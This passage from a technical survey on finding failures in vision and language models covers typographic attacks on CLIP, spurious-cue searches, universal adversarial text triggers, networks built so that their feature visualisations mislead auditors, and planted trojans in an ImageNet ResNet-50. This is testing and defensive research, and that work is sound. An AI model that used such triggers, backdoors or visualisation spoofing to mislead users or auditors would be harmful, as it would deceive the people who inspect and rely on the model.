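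Casper and colleagues argue that the main weakness of slices is that they can't contain a condition missing from the data. One of the trojans in their benchmark made a network label as "bullfrog" 95.8% of pictures that had a certain smiley-face emoji pasted in. Clustering a test set without the emoji can't reveal this. Rare conditions are also hard to find. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a method that needs at least ten pictures can find a weakness within one class only if the condition appears in at least a fifth of them.

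Accurate models also make fewer mistakes to study. Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 made too few errors for their main experiment, so they used a weaker one trained on a fifth of the data. An attack can still search for failures when a test set contains almost none.

Searching beyond the test set can also be quick. Gao and colleagues limited AdaVision's users to 20 minutes of testing, and the groups those users found still had much higher failure rates than those Domino found. But AdaVision's web search doesn't measure how common each group is.

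An engineer with plenty of labelled data from the setting where the model will be used should therefore start with the model's errors on that data. This takes little effort, and the common failures it exposes are usually the most urgent. The attack should come first if such data does not exist yet, if the dangerous conditions are too rare to collect, or if someone may choose inputs to fool the model.

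HiBug2 predicts further error slices by swapping a tag in a known slice for a similar one, or by asking a GPT model to guess. An image classifier's accuracy was 7.6% lower than usual on slices predicted by swapping and 18.4% lower on those predicted by guessing. An engineer can also take a condition that an attack has exposed, such as flies on flowers, and count how often it appears in photographs from actual use.

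## Searching for failures in multimodal and language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a program can find its mistakes by comparing each answer with a label. A vision-language model answers in free text, so it can be unclear whether an answer is a mistake, as when the model calls a limousine "a long black car". Testers usually have another model, called a judge, decide, and the judge's errors affect the measured failure rate.

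The correct answer can also change when the tester changes the input. Changing a car from red to blue doesn't affect the label "car", but it does change the answer to "What colour is the car?" Outside testers often have only black-box access, because companies offer many of these models only through their own interfaces.

### Handwritten labels and logos

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a new kind of fault in CLIP. Many of the model's neurons respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If a word activates the same neurons as an object, writing that word on something else might change CLIP's answer. Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on everyday objects, such as an apple marked "iPod", and the labels often changed the answer.

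To measure the effect, they printed a piece of text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet test pictures. The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The table shows how often CLIP's features then led to the wrong class.

| Text added | Wrong class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

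The dollar signs are more informative than "shark" because they do not name the class. Goh and colleagues found this attack by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price" and "cheap", so an engineer could predict that a price tag might cause the same mistake, and test it.

Later researchers looked for the cause of these errors inside the model. According to the review in *QuISE* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) related them to an image encoder that mixes written and visual concepts. *Dyslexify* (2025) located attention heads in the later layers that carry written words to the output. These heads are therefore a target for repair.

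*SCAM* (2025) provides a controlled test for newer models. Nine people photographed objects beside misleading handwritten words. The dataset pairs each photo with a clean version of the same scene and a version with digitally added text, so engineers can separate the effect of the word from that of the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that SCAM's misleading words lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models.

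*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) showed that text unrelated to the wrong answer and graphics without any text can also mislead models. Artifacts chosen for one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another, which suggests that the models learned similar associations from similar web data. *SLANT* (2024) is a partly automatic tool for finding logos that mislead models in this way. Earlier researchers had found that models use Chinese watermarks as a cue for the ImageNet class "carton", but their method required them to know roughly what to look for.

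*Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) found that models often report words in logos that contain no text. Flipping, rotating or blurring the logo did not stop this, though covering parts of it was the most disruptive change.

### SpurLens: missed and invented objects

Ordinary objects in a scene can mislead a vision-language model just as logos do. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for such cues. To find what a model associates with fire hydrants, for example, the tool works as follows:

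1. Ask GPT-4 for up to 32 objects or backgrounds that often appear with hydrants, and discard any that are part of a hydrant or hard to detect.
2. Run an object detector that scores every picture for each cue, such as a road.
3. For each cue, take the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. Ask the model under test, in three different wordings, whether each picture contains a hydrant.
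5. Compare how often it answers "yes" in the two groups, and keep the cue with the largest gap.

The gap measures how much more often the model misses a hydrant when the cue is absent or, in pictures without a hydrant, how much more often it reports one when the cue is present. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. It also reported a hydrant that was not there seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

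The table gives averages over the object classes of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | Invented, with cue | Invented, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

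GPT-4o-mini missed about an eighth of the objects when the cue was present and about a third when it was absent. It reported objects that weren't in the image eight times as often when the cue was present. One of the strongest cues for LLaVA was a feeder, which made it report a bird. Neuhaus and colleagues had found nearly the same association in ImageNet classifiers.

These gaps come from the strongest cue in each class, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. Chance also inflates them. With 100 pictures in each group and accuracy near 90%, chance alone would typically separate two groups by about 4 points, and the largest of 32 independent differences would be about 8 or 9 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them significant, but some of the recognition gap is probably still noise. Chance matters less for the gaps in invented objects,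 which are rare without the cue.

Missing labels are another problem. Hosseini and colleagues left out keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's annotators often failed to mark them. If the annotators missed other objects too, they probably missed more of them in pictures with the cue, and some objects counted as invented may actually be in the pictures.

Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers removed the image tokens covering the object and asked the same question. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO pictures with strong cues, compared with 15.1% of those without. It also answered "yes" for 5.5% of entirely black pictures, so some of these answers do not depend on the picture.

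When told to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, all three models hallucinated more objects in Spurious ImageNet's pictures. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. A simple classifier trained only on features from an image encoder showed gaps of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's, so at least part of the bias arises before the language model processes the image features.

SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 proposes and the detector recognises. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show that some cues are invisible. They recompressed ImageNet's training images so that compression settings correlated with class, and varied the strength of the correlation. The stronger it was, the more the trained network's predictions depended on compression, a dependence that no list of objects and backgrounds would reveal.

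### MultiMon: different inputs that look the same to a model

If two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong, so a tester can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a tool built on this principle. It tests the text encoder of CLIP, which many image generators use to process prompts. If the encoder gives "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" nearly the same embedding, the generator has little basis for drawing them differently.

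MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike, provided that a separate language model gives them clearly different embeddings. GPT-4 then describes patterns in these pairs, such as "negation" or "quantifiers". It writes 82 new pairs that fit each description, and the tool checks whether CLIP also confuses those.

This produced 14 kinds of failure. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs, and for seven it confused at least three quarters. When Tong and colleagues asked language models to guess CLIP's weaknesses without the collected pairs, their answers included only two of the 14, and CLIP confused 29.3% of the resulting pairs.

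To test whether similar embeddings lead to wrong pictures, Tong and colleagues gave four image generators 100 of MultiMon's prompt pairs and 100 pairs from a version of the tool that had started from random sentences. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which version had supplied the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of the others. A video generator made the same kind of error, showing a turning wind turbine when asked for "a wind turbine at rest".

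A shared CLIP encoder explains only some of the failures that products have in common. About 70% of a small set of MultiMon's prompts also failed on DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder instead of CLIP, and on DALL-E 3. Running MultiMon directly on T5 revealed eight kinds of failure, including confusion over what a pronoun refers to, which CLIP had not shown.

### Training a model to ask difficult questions

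MultiMon needs embeddings, which a company may not disclose. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* needs only the model's answers. Its researchers train one vision-language model, the questioner, to write questions that another model, the target, answers wrongly. A third model judges each exchange, and the questioner receives the reward

$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)\;-\;\lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

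Here $V$ is 1 if the question is clear and the picture contains the answer, and $C$ is 1 if the target answers correctly. Both are 0 otherwise. The questioner is rewarded only for valid questions that the target gets wrong, and is penalized for invalid ones. The two $\delta$ terms are larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier failures on the same picture and starts with less common words. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between reward and penalty.

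The researchers used 1,000 COCO images and first tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. It failed 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 32.2% of the untrained questioner's and 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. The questions became longer and more indirect during training. One asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, so the tested model has to find three objects and work out how they are arranged.

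Without the diversity terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner collapsed into a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". A high failure rate from a search like this may mean that it found the same weakness repeatedly.

The weak point is the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers used for the final results but not in training. When people checked a set of its verdicts on the target's answers, they agreed with only 75% of them. The measured rates are therefore rough, although the comparison between methods can still hold if the judge makes similar errors on all of them.

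Testing larger targets shows which failures become much less common with model size. On questions about fine differences, the failure rate fell from 58.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions about signs, it fell only from 57.5% to 49.9%, and the result for logos was similar. A low failure rate can also reflect a weak questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of one questioner's questions about user interfaces, but 50.0% of those from a larger one.

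These results show which skills the model lacks, but not which feature misled it. To find that feature, an engineer would have to take a question about a traffic light that the model got wrong and change the picture one detail at a time.

### Changing the picture and the question together

Editing a picture or a question may change the correct answer, so a tester who counts every changed output as a failure will count some correct answers as mistakes. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens. The tool starts from a picture and question that the model answers correctly, makes variants of both, and tests each variant alone before combining them. It edits a picture by converting it to a grid of codes, each representing a reusable piece of visual content, and swapping the most common codes for others. It uses language models to reword the question.

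A judge then sees the original example and the new input, but not the model's output, and decides whether the correct answer is still the same. It assesses the output only after making that decision. In tests of six task-specific models, the judge confirmed 81.7% of about 148,000 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the edit had changed the correct answer. When people labelled samples of the confirmed failures, they agreed with 89% to 95% of them.

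Some mistakes appear only when the image and the question both change. In one example, a model answered "brown" to the question "What color are the donuts?" It gave the same answer when VLTest shifted only the shading of the donuts, and when VLTest changed only the question, to "Which color do these donuts have?" With both changes, it answered "yellow".

That does not prove that the two changes interact. Suppose a model scores "brown" 2 points above "yellow". The new shading alone reduces this lead by 1.2 points, and the new wording alone reduces it by 1.1. Neither change flips the answer alone, but together they would produce a lead of −0.3 and flip it, even if each had exactly its usual effect. Duan and colleagues made this calculation for about 85,000 joint failures. Adding the separate effects predicted 83.5% of them, and only 16.5% required an interaction between picture and text.

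They also tested Qwen3-VL at two sizes, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tool found between 112 and 250 joint failures per 1,000 combined tests, depending on the model and task. The figures for the two commercial models come from at most 50 starting examples per task. None of these rates estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the tool tries many variants of one example and starts with combinations whose parts the model handles correctly.

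VLTest is better at finding failures than at explaining them. Nobody chooses in advance what a code swap will change, so a person has to describe the edit afterwards. Two of the researchers sorted 180 of the failures by hand. In 52 of them, the model attached a property to the wrong thing or confused one thing with another. Spatial or other relations accounted for 46, and quantities or the scope of a statement accounted for 34.

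### Triggers that people can read

In text, the counterpart of an adversarial patch is a universal trigger, a short run of words that changes a model's answer when a tester adds it to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced a search for them in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the search uses the model's gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one word with another:

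$$e_i\leftarrow\arg\min_{e'}\;(e'-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the trigger's $i$-th word, $e'$ ranges over all word embeddings in the vocabulary, and $L$ is the loss for the tester's chosen wrong answer, averaged over many inputs. The search replaces each word in turn with the one that should lower the loss most, then repeats.

The single word "nobody" was one trigger for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding such words to the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where it did follow from the first. People writing the dataset's contradictory sentences had often used negative words, so the models had learned to treat those words as signs of contradiction. Mu and Andreas later found a neuron that also associated negative words with contradiction.

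For a model that rates film reviews, however, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which made the model classify positive reviews as negative. If a trigger suggests that a model overreacts to negation, an engineer can test this with ordinary sentences that contain negation, but "zoning tapping fiennes" suggests no such test. It resembles the unrecognisable pixel patch that makes a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2021) applied the remedy used for images, searching the latent representations of a text generator to find triggers closer to ordinary English. Even a readable trigger may work for a hidden reason, so the engineer should check that synonyms have the same effect.

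### Rewording guided by explanations

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's outputs for two related inputs are related as expected, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. If a tester rewords a film review without changing its meaning, the model's rating should stay the same. The difficulty is choosing which words to change. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) used feature attribution to find the words that influence the model most. One of its attribution methods hides each word in turn and records how far the model's score falls.

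A language model then either weakens the most influential word, such as by changing "superb" to "good", or inserts a distracting word taken from examples that the model got wrong. To check that the meaning hasn't changed, another model estimates the probability that each version follows from the other, and the tool uses the lower of the two. It also rejects variants that read much less naturally than the original.

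The tested models were small, with 66 million to 500 million parameters, and developers had adapted them to classify film reviews, news articles or software bug reports. Guided changes produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as unguided ones. Some models relied too heavily on names of people and organisations, while those that generated the label as text were sensitive to formatting. Engineers can act on both faults, for example by swapping the names in the training articles.

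The check on meaning is imperfect. In one illustration, the tool changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and estimates a 0.65 probability that the two are equivalent. A person could reasonably rate the second sentence as negative, so a model that did the same would not have failed. Some kinds of attribution also require access to the model's internals, though attribution by hiding words requires only its output scores.

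### Agents that look for a described behaviour

To test a model that writes long answers, an engineer may start with a behaviour, such as inventing facts about a real person, and search for ordinary prompts that cause it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. The investigator model receives a target behaviour and writes prompts to elicit it. Training rewards prompts that make the behaviour more likely and discourages the investigator from repeating strategies. In tests on false statements, the prompts produced a hallucination rate of 85%.

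The prompts are readable, so an engineer can look for a pattern in them and write new ones to test it. But the easiest way to get a false statement out of a model is to ask for one, just as the easiest way to make a classifier answer "fly" is to draw a fly. A made-up answer reveals a fault when the prompt asks an ordinary question about a real person, but it reveals little when the prompt asks for a made-up biography. The reward therefore has to penalise prompts that request the behaviour outright. Researchers can check the search on models with planted behaviours, as they do with trojans in image classifiers.

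## Checking that the explanation is the real cause

Suppose a search suggests that coloured balls make a classifier mistake bees for flies. That explanation may sound right but be wrong. Something in the picture that people can't see may be causing the mistake, or the result may be a chance finding picked out of hundreds. The description "coloured balls" may be too broad or too narrow. Or coloured balls may be common in pictures that the classifier gets wrong for another reason. Each of these errors needs its own test.

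### A hidden pattern does the work

Casper and colleagues raise this possibility about their own patches. A person looking at an optimised patch will notice the coloured balls and stop there, but the network may be responding to a texture between them.

An engineer can check the explanation by swapping in other natural examples of the object, such as ten photographs of different traffic lights, beads and billiard balls. If most of them cause the mistake, the visible object is probably responsible. If only one does, something else in that photograph probably matters.

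Swapping tests whether the object is enough to cause the mistake. To test whether the mistake depends on it, the engineer can also remove the object and keep everything else. If a patch still fools the network after someone paints over the balls, the mistake does not depend on them. Painting over part of a picture could itself affect the result, so the engineer should paint over an equally large area elsewhere for comparison.

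### How far to trust a synthetic picture

Researchers often explain a unit in a network with a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture optimised to activate that unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this picture is unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

They started with two units of InceptionV1, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation, and wired these together:

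$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $k$ is a large constant. For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ responds to feathers, just like $F$. During visualisation, $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and the picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet only fell from 69.15% to 68.74%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

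They also did this without the classifier. Visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they added units to a ResNet-50 that stay silent until activations reach that level. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so this is mainly a concern for auditors who did not train the model themselves. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. So for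 most of its layers, the network processes a synthetic picture of a cat very differently from a photograph of a cat.

They also proved that a visualisation cannot guarantee much about ordinary inputs. At best, it shows where a unit's output $f$ is highest and lowest. Someone who knows only this can always guess the midpoint, and the guess will be wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

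For neural networks in general, no other way of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because another network can have the same highest and lowest points and behave differently in between. This worst-case result doesn't mean that visualisations usually mislead. The same reasoning applies to adversarial patches, which are also extreme inputs. A patch that fools the network shows how the network behaves at that extreme, but not how it responds to ordinary pictures.

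Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming an explanation. Experiments with people support using photographs as well. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) tested how well people could predict which pictures would strongly activate part of a network. People scored 82% after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% after seeing natural photographs that strongly activated the same part, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one example picture, the scores were 65% and 73%. The experiments did not test attacks, but they suggest that natural patches are better than synthetic ones for showing someone a suspected weakness.

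Photographs can mislead because people are good at finding a theme in any set of pictures or sentences. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the examples that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions in a network's activations. They found coherent patterns about as often for the random directions as for the neurons.

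### Luck picks the winner

A search that tries many candidates and keeps the best will keep some that were merely lucky. SNAFUE, the automated search for natural patches, tests 300 candidates on 50 photographs each and keeps ten. Suppose that every candidate has a true success rate of 10%, so that none is better than any other. The chance that a given patch succeeds on at least ten of the 50 photographs is

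$$\sum_{k=10}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 0.0245$$

Among 300 patches that each succeed about 10% of the time, about seven would reach a success rate of 20% by luck alone. The ten best would average about 20% on the photographs used to choose them, but only about 10% on new ones. Choosing the patches on one set of photographs and reporting their success on another avoids this problem.

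Casper and colleagues do not seem to have done this. They screened the 300 candidates on all 50 validation photographs of the source class, then reported success rates for the ten chosen patches over 50 source photographs. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and they describe no separate set for the final test. Their published success rates are therefore probably too high. (The search ranks patches by the rise in the network's confidence instead of by success rate, but luck affects both.)

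The finding that 6.9% of the natural patches worked at least half the time is less inflated by luck than this example suggests. A patch with a true success rate of 10% would almost never succeed on at least 25 of 50 photographs. One with a true rate of 40% would do so about one time in ten, so the inflation comes from patches that are already fairly good. Casper and colleagues also screened their control patches in the same proportion, so luck raised both results, and the comparison between them is fairer than either number alone.

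Weaker criteria are much easier to meet by chance. In an attempt to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects, 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph. If all the patches were equally good, a success rate of only about 1.5% per photograph would produce that result.

An engineer repeating the search could screen on 25 of the photographs and report results on the other 25. New photographs would be better, because with only 25, a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. ImageNet's training photographs are a poor substitute because the network has already learned from them.

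### The words cover too much or too little

Once the patches pass a fresh test, someone still has to identify what they have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step for five of SNAFUE's attacks. They used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to describe each of the ten patches, then used ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise from the captions what all or most of the patches had in common.

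The summaries correctly named the cats that made the network label envelopes as cartons and the children that made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. For two other attacks, they named the objects but left out the colours that seemed to matter, which were black and white for the patches that suggested killer whales and red for the cars that suggested fiddler crabs. For the parallel lines that suggested spatulas, ChatGPT reported no common theme. One likely reason is that BLIP described each picture separately, so a shared colour could be lost before ChatGPT compared the captions.

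"Cars make the network see fiddler crabs" is too broad, because it includes blue cars, and may also be too narrow, because a red mug might work just as well. Pasting in more red cars cannot settle this, since every candidate description predicts the same result. The engineer needs objects on which the descriptions disagree:

| Pasted object | If any car works | If anything red works | If only red cars work |
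|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | "fiddler crab" | "fiddler crab" | "fiddler crab" |
| Blue car | "fiddler crab" | correct answer | correct answer |
| Red mug | correct answer | "fiddler crab" | correct answer |

The same test applies to descriptions that people write. Casper and colleagues judged the summaries against their own reading of the patches, so their trial measured whether the program agreed with people, not whether "red" fools the network. A newer vision-language model that looks at all ten pictures together might notice the colour, but its answer would still be a guess for the engineer to test.

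### The feature only accompanies the failure

Methods that sort a model's existing mistakes find features that are more common when the model fails. Such a feature may have nothing to do with the cause. To find out, an engineer has to change the feature and leave everything else alone. For a picture $x$ and an edit that adds the feature, the quantity of interest is

$$P\big(\text{error on } x \text{ with the feature added}\big)-P\big(\text{error on } x \text{ unchanged}\big)$$

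averaged over the same pictures. Comparing pictures that happen to have the feature with pictures that happen to lack it can give a very different number.

For example, Jain and colleagues' chest X-ray model wrongly reported fluid about twice as often when the X-ray was taken from the front. The cause could be the patient's position or the poorer clarity of those X-rays. Nobody can change the position after the X-ray is taken, but an engineer can blur the clearer X-rays until they match the others. If the error rate on them then doubles, poor clarity is enough to explain the gap. If it does not change, the position could still be the cause, as could the severity of the patient's illness, which no edit can remove.

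Every edit needs a control, such as Prabhu and colleagues' rebuilt photographs. Where possible, the engineer should also make the change in both directions, adding the feature to pictures the model gets right and removing it from pictures it gets wrong.

Looking at an explanation is a poor substitute for editing the image, because even people who have seen what activates a unit often cannot predict what a small change will do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 60% of the time with no visualisation and 68% of the time with synthetic ones. Simpler kinds of visualisation helped about as much.

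### Pixel attacks and shared directions

All four tests assume that a failure has a cause people can name. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of pixel attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trace them to useful patterns in the training data that people can't see. A rival explanation is superposition, the sharing of neurons between features.

If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, the layer holds $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer that looks for feature $j$ reads

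$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any natural picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with $v_j$, increasing each by only 0.05 raises the reading for feature $j$ by 0.5, and no single object or texture would be the cause.

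*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, training against attacks reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For real ResNet-18s, they had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, worked better on more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changes.

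Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack the theory predicts. In a small linear classifier, let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and let $w_j$ be the direction from which the network reads class $j$. The best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is then

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

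Attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer needed to overlap, and all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, then tested whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack moved the scores of classes other than the source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The network with the two-dimensional layer classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten dimensions. The theory fits best when the layer is too narrow for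 the network to classify well. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

A separate group repeated the small-scale experiments in 2026 and reproduced the main results. The attacks matched the predicted direction almost perfectly. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 100% to about 19% as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. Random perturbations that happened to succeed also had a similarity of 0.64 with the predicted direction in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest, so any successful attack would show some of this agreement. The replication did not cover image classifiers.

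Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that conflict with the stronger claim. If superposition were the cause of vulnerability, robust training should always reduce it. They estimated the number of features a layer uses as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. Robust training up to doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wide networks with easy tasks tended to gain features, and narrow networks with hard tasks tended to lose them.

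This measure and Gorton and Lewis's both depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers a network's features, so neither is conclusive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. The two accounts may also both be partly right, since a network that learns many invisible patterns from its data has more features to fit in.

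Superposition can also make it harder to name the visible cause of a failure. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley trained a digit classifier that squeezes 128 features into two dimensions. Its accuracy was 94.34%, compared with 95.81% without the compression. The features for 5 ended up between those for 3 and those for 0, so a hand-drawn mixture of a 3 and a 0, in plain black and white, made the network answer "5". Wilkinson and Anley do not claim that this explains pixel attacks.

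A person can name what is in that drawing, and other drawings of the same mixture would probably also fool the network. But searching the training data for 3s and 0s labelled "5" would not explain the error, because it comes from how the network arranged its features.

Testing the same input on other networks, as Mu and Andreas did, doesn't always show whether a mistake comes from the training data or from how the network arranges its features. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, the share of attacks that carried over to another network rose from 5% to 98% when certain features regularly occurred together in the data, because the networks then arranged their features in similar ways. Several networks can therefore share a mistake even if they didn't learn it from a misleading group of pictures.

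### What a successful prediction proves

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to come up with an interpretation and harder to show that it is useful, so they judge an explanation by whether it predicts which combinations of natural objects will make the network fail. If someone pastes a traffic light onto a picture of a bee and the network answers "fly" as predicted, the explanation has passed a causal test, because the person added the traffic light on purpose and it did not merely accompany the failure. This follows Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use synthetic pictures to suggest ideas and natural ones to test them.

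How much this proves depends on how many predictions failed first. Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for the bee attack. If a randomly chosen object had a 10% chance of working, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time:

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

An engineer should report every attempt and try the same number of unrelated objects. Predicting the exact wrong answer also helps, though "fly" is not a very surprising mistake for a picture of a bee. Predicting that an object will leave the answer unchanged is just as valuable, because some of those predictions will be wrong if the description is too broad.

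A successful prediction also applies only to the kind of picture the engineer tested. A traffic light pasted over a bee may hide its wings, cut across its outline and appear at an impossible size. None of this happens when a real traffic light stands behind a bee, so the engineer would need photographs of that scene to know whether the classifier makes the same mistake there.

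## Measuring whether the tools help people find faults

Even when a set of adversarial patches reflects the real cause of a failure, an engineer may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Testing whether a tool helps therefore requires a trial with people and a way to score their answers. Researchers can't fully score answers about an ordinary classifier because nobody has a complete list of its faults. If a participant reports that coloured balls make a ResNet-50 classify images as "fly", a researcher can check that report but can't count the faults the participant missed.

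When researchers plant a trojan in a model, they know the right answer and can mark every reply. Casper and colleagues point out that the task also resembles searching for an unknown fault, because ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger.

### Twelve trojans and nine tools

For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They picked a wrong label at random for each trojan, then trained the network for two more passes over ImageNet with a small share of the images altered. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

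| Kind of trojan | Triggers | Training pictures altered | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji, clownfish, green star or strawberry pasted into the picture | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | The whole picture repainted to look like jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork, apple, sandwich or doughnut already in the photograph | 1 in 1,500 per object | 30.8% to 42.8% |

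The researchers blurred the edges of the patches because the network might otherwise have learned to associate a sharp square outline with the label "bullfrog". For the natural features, they changed labels but no pixels. For example, they used an object detector to find photographs that contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada". They consider these trojans the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

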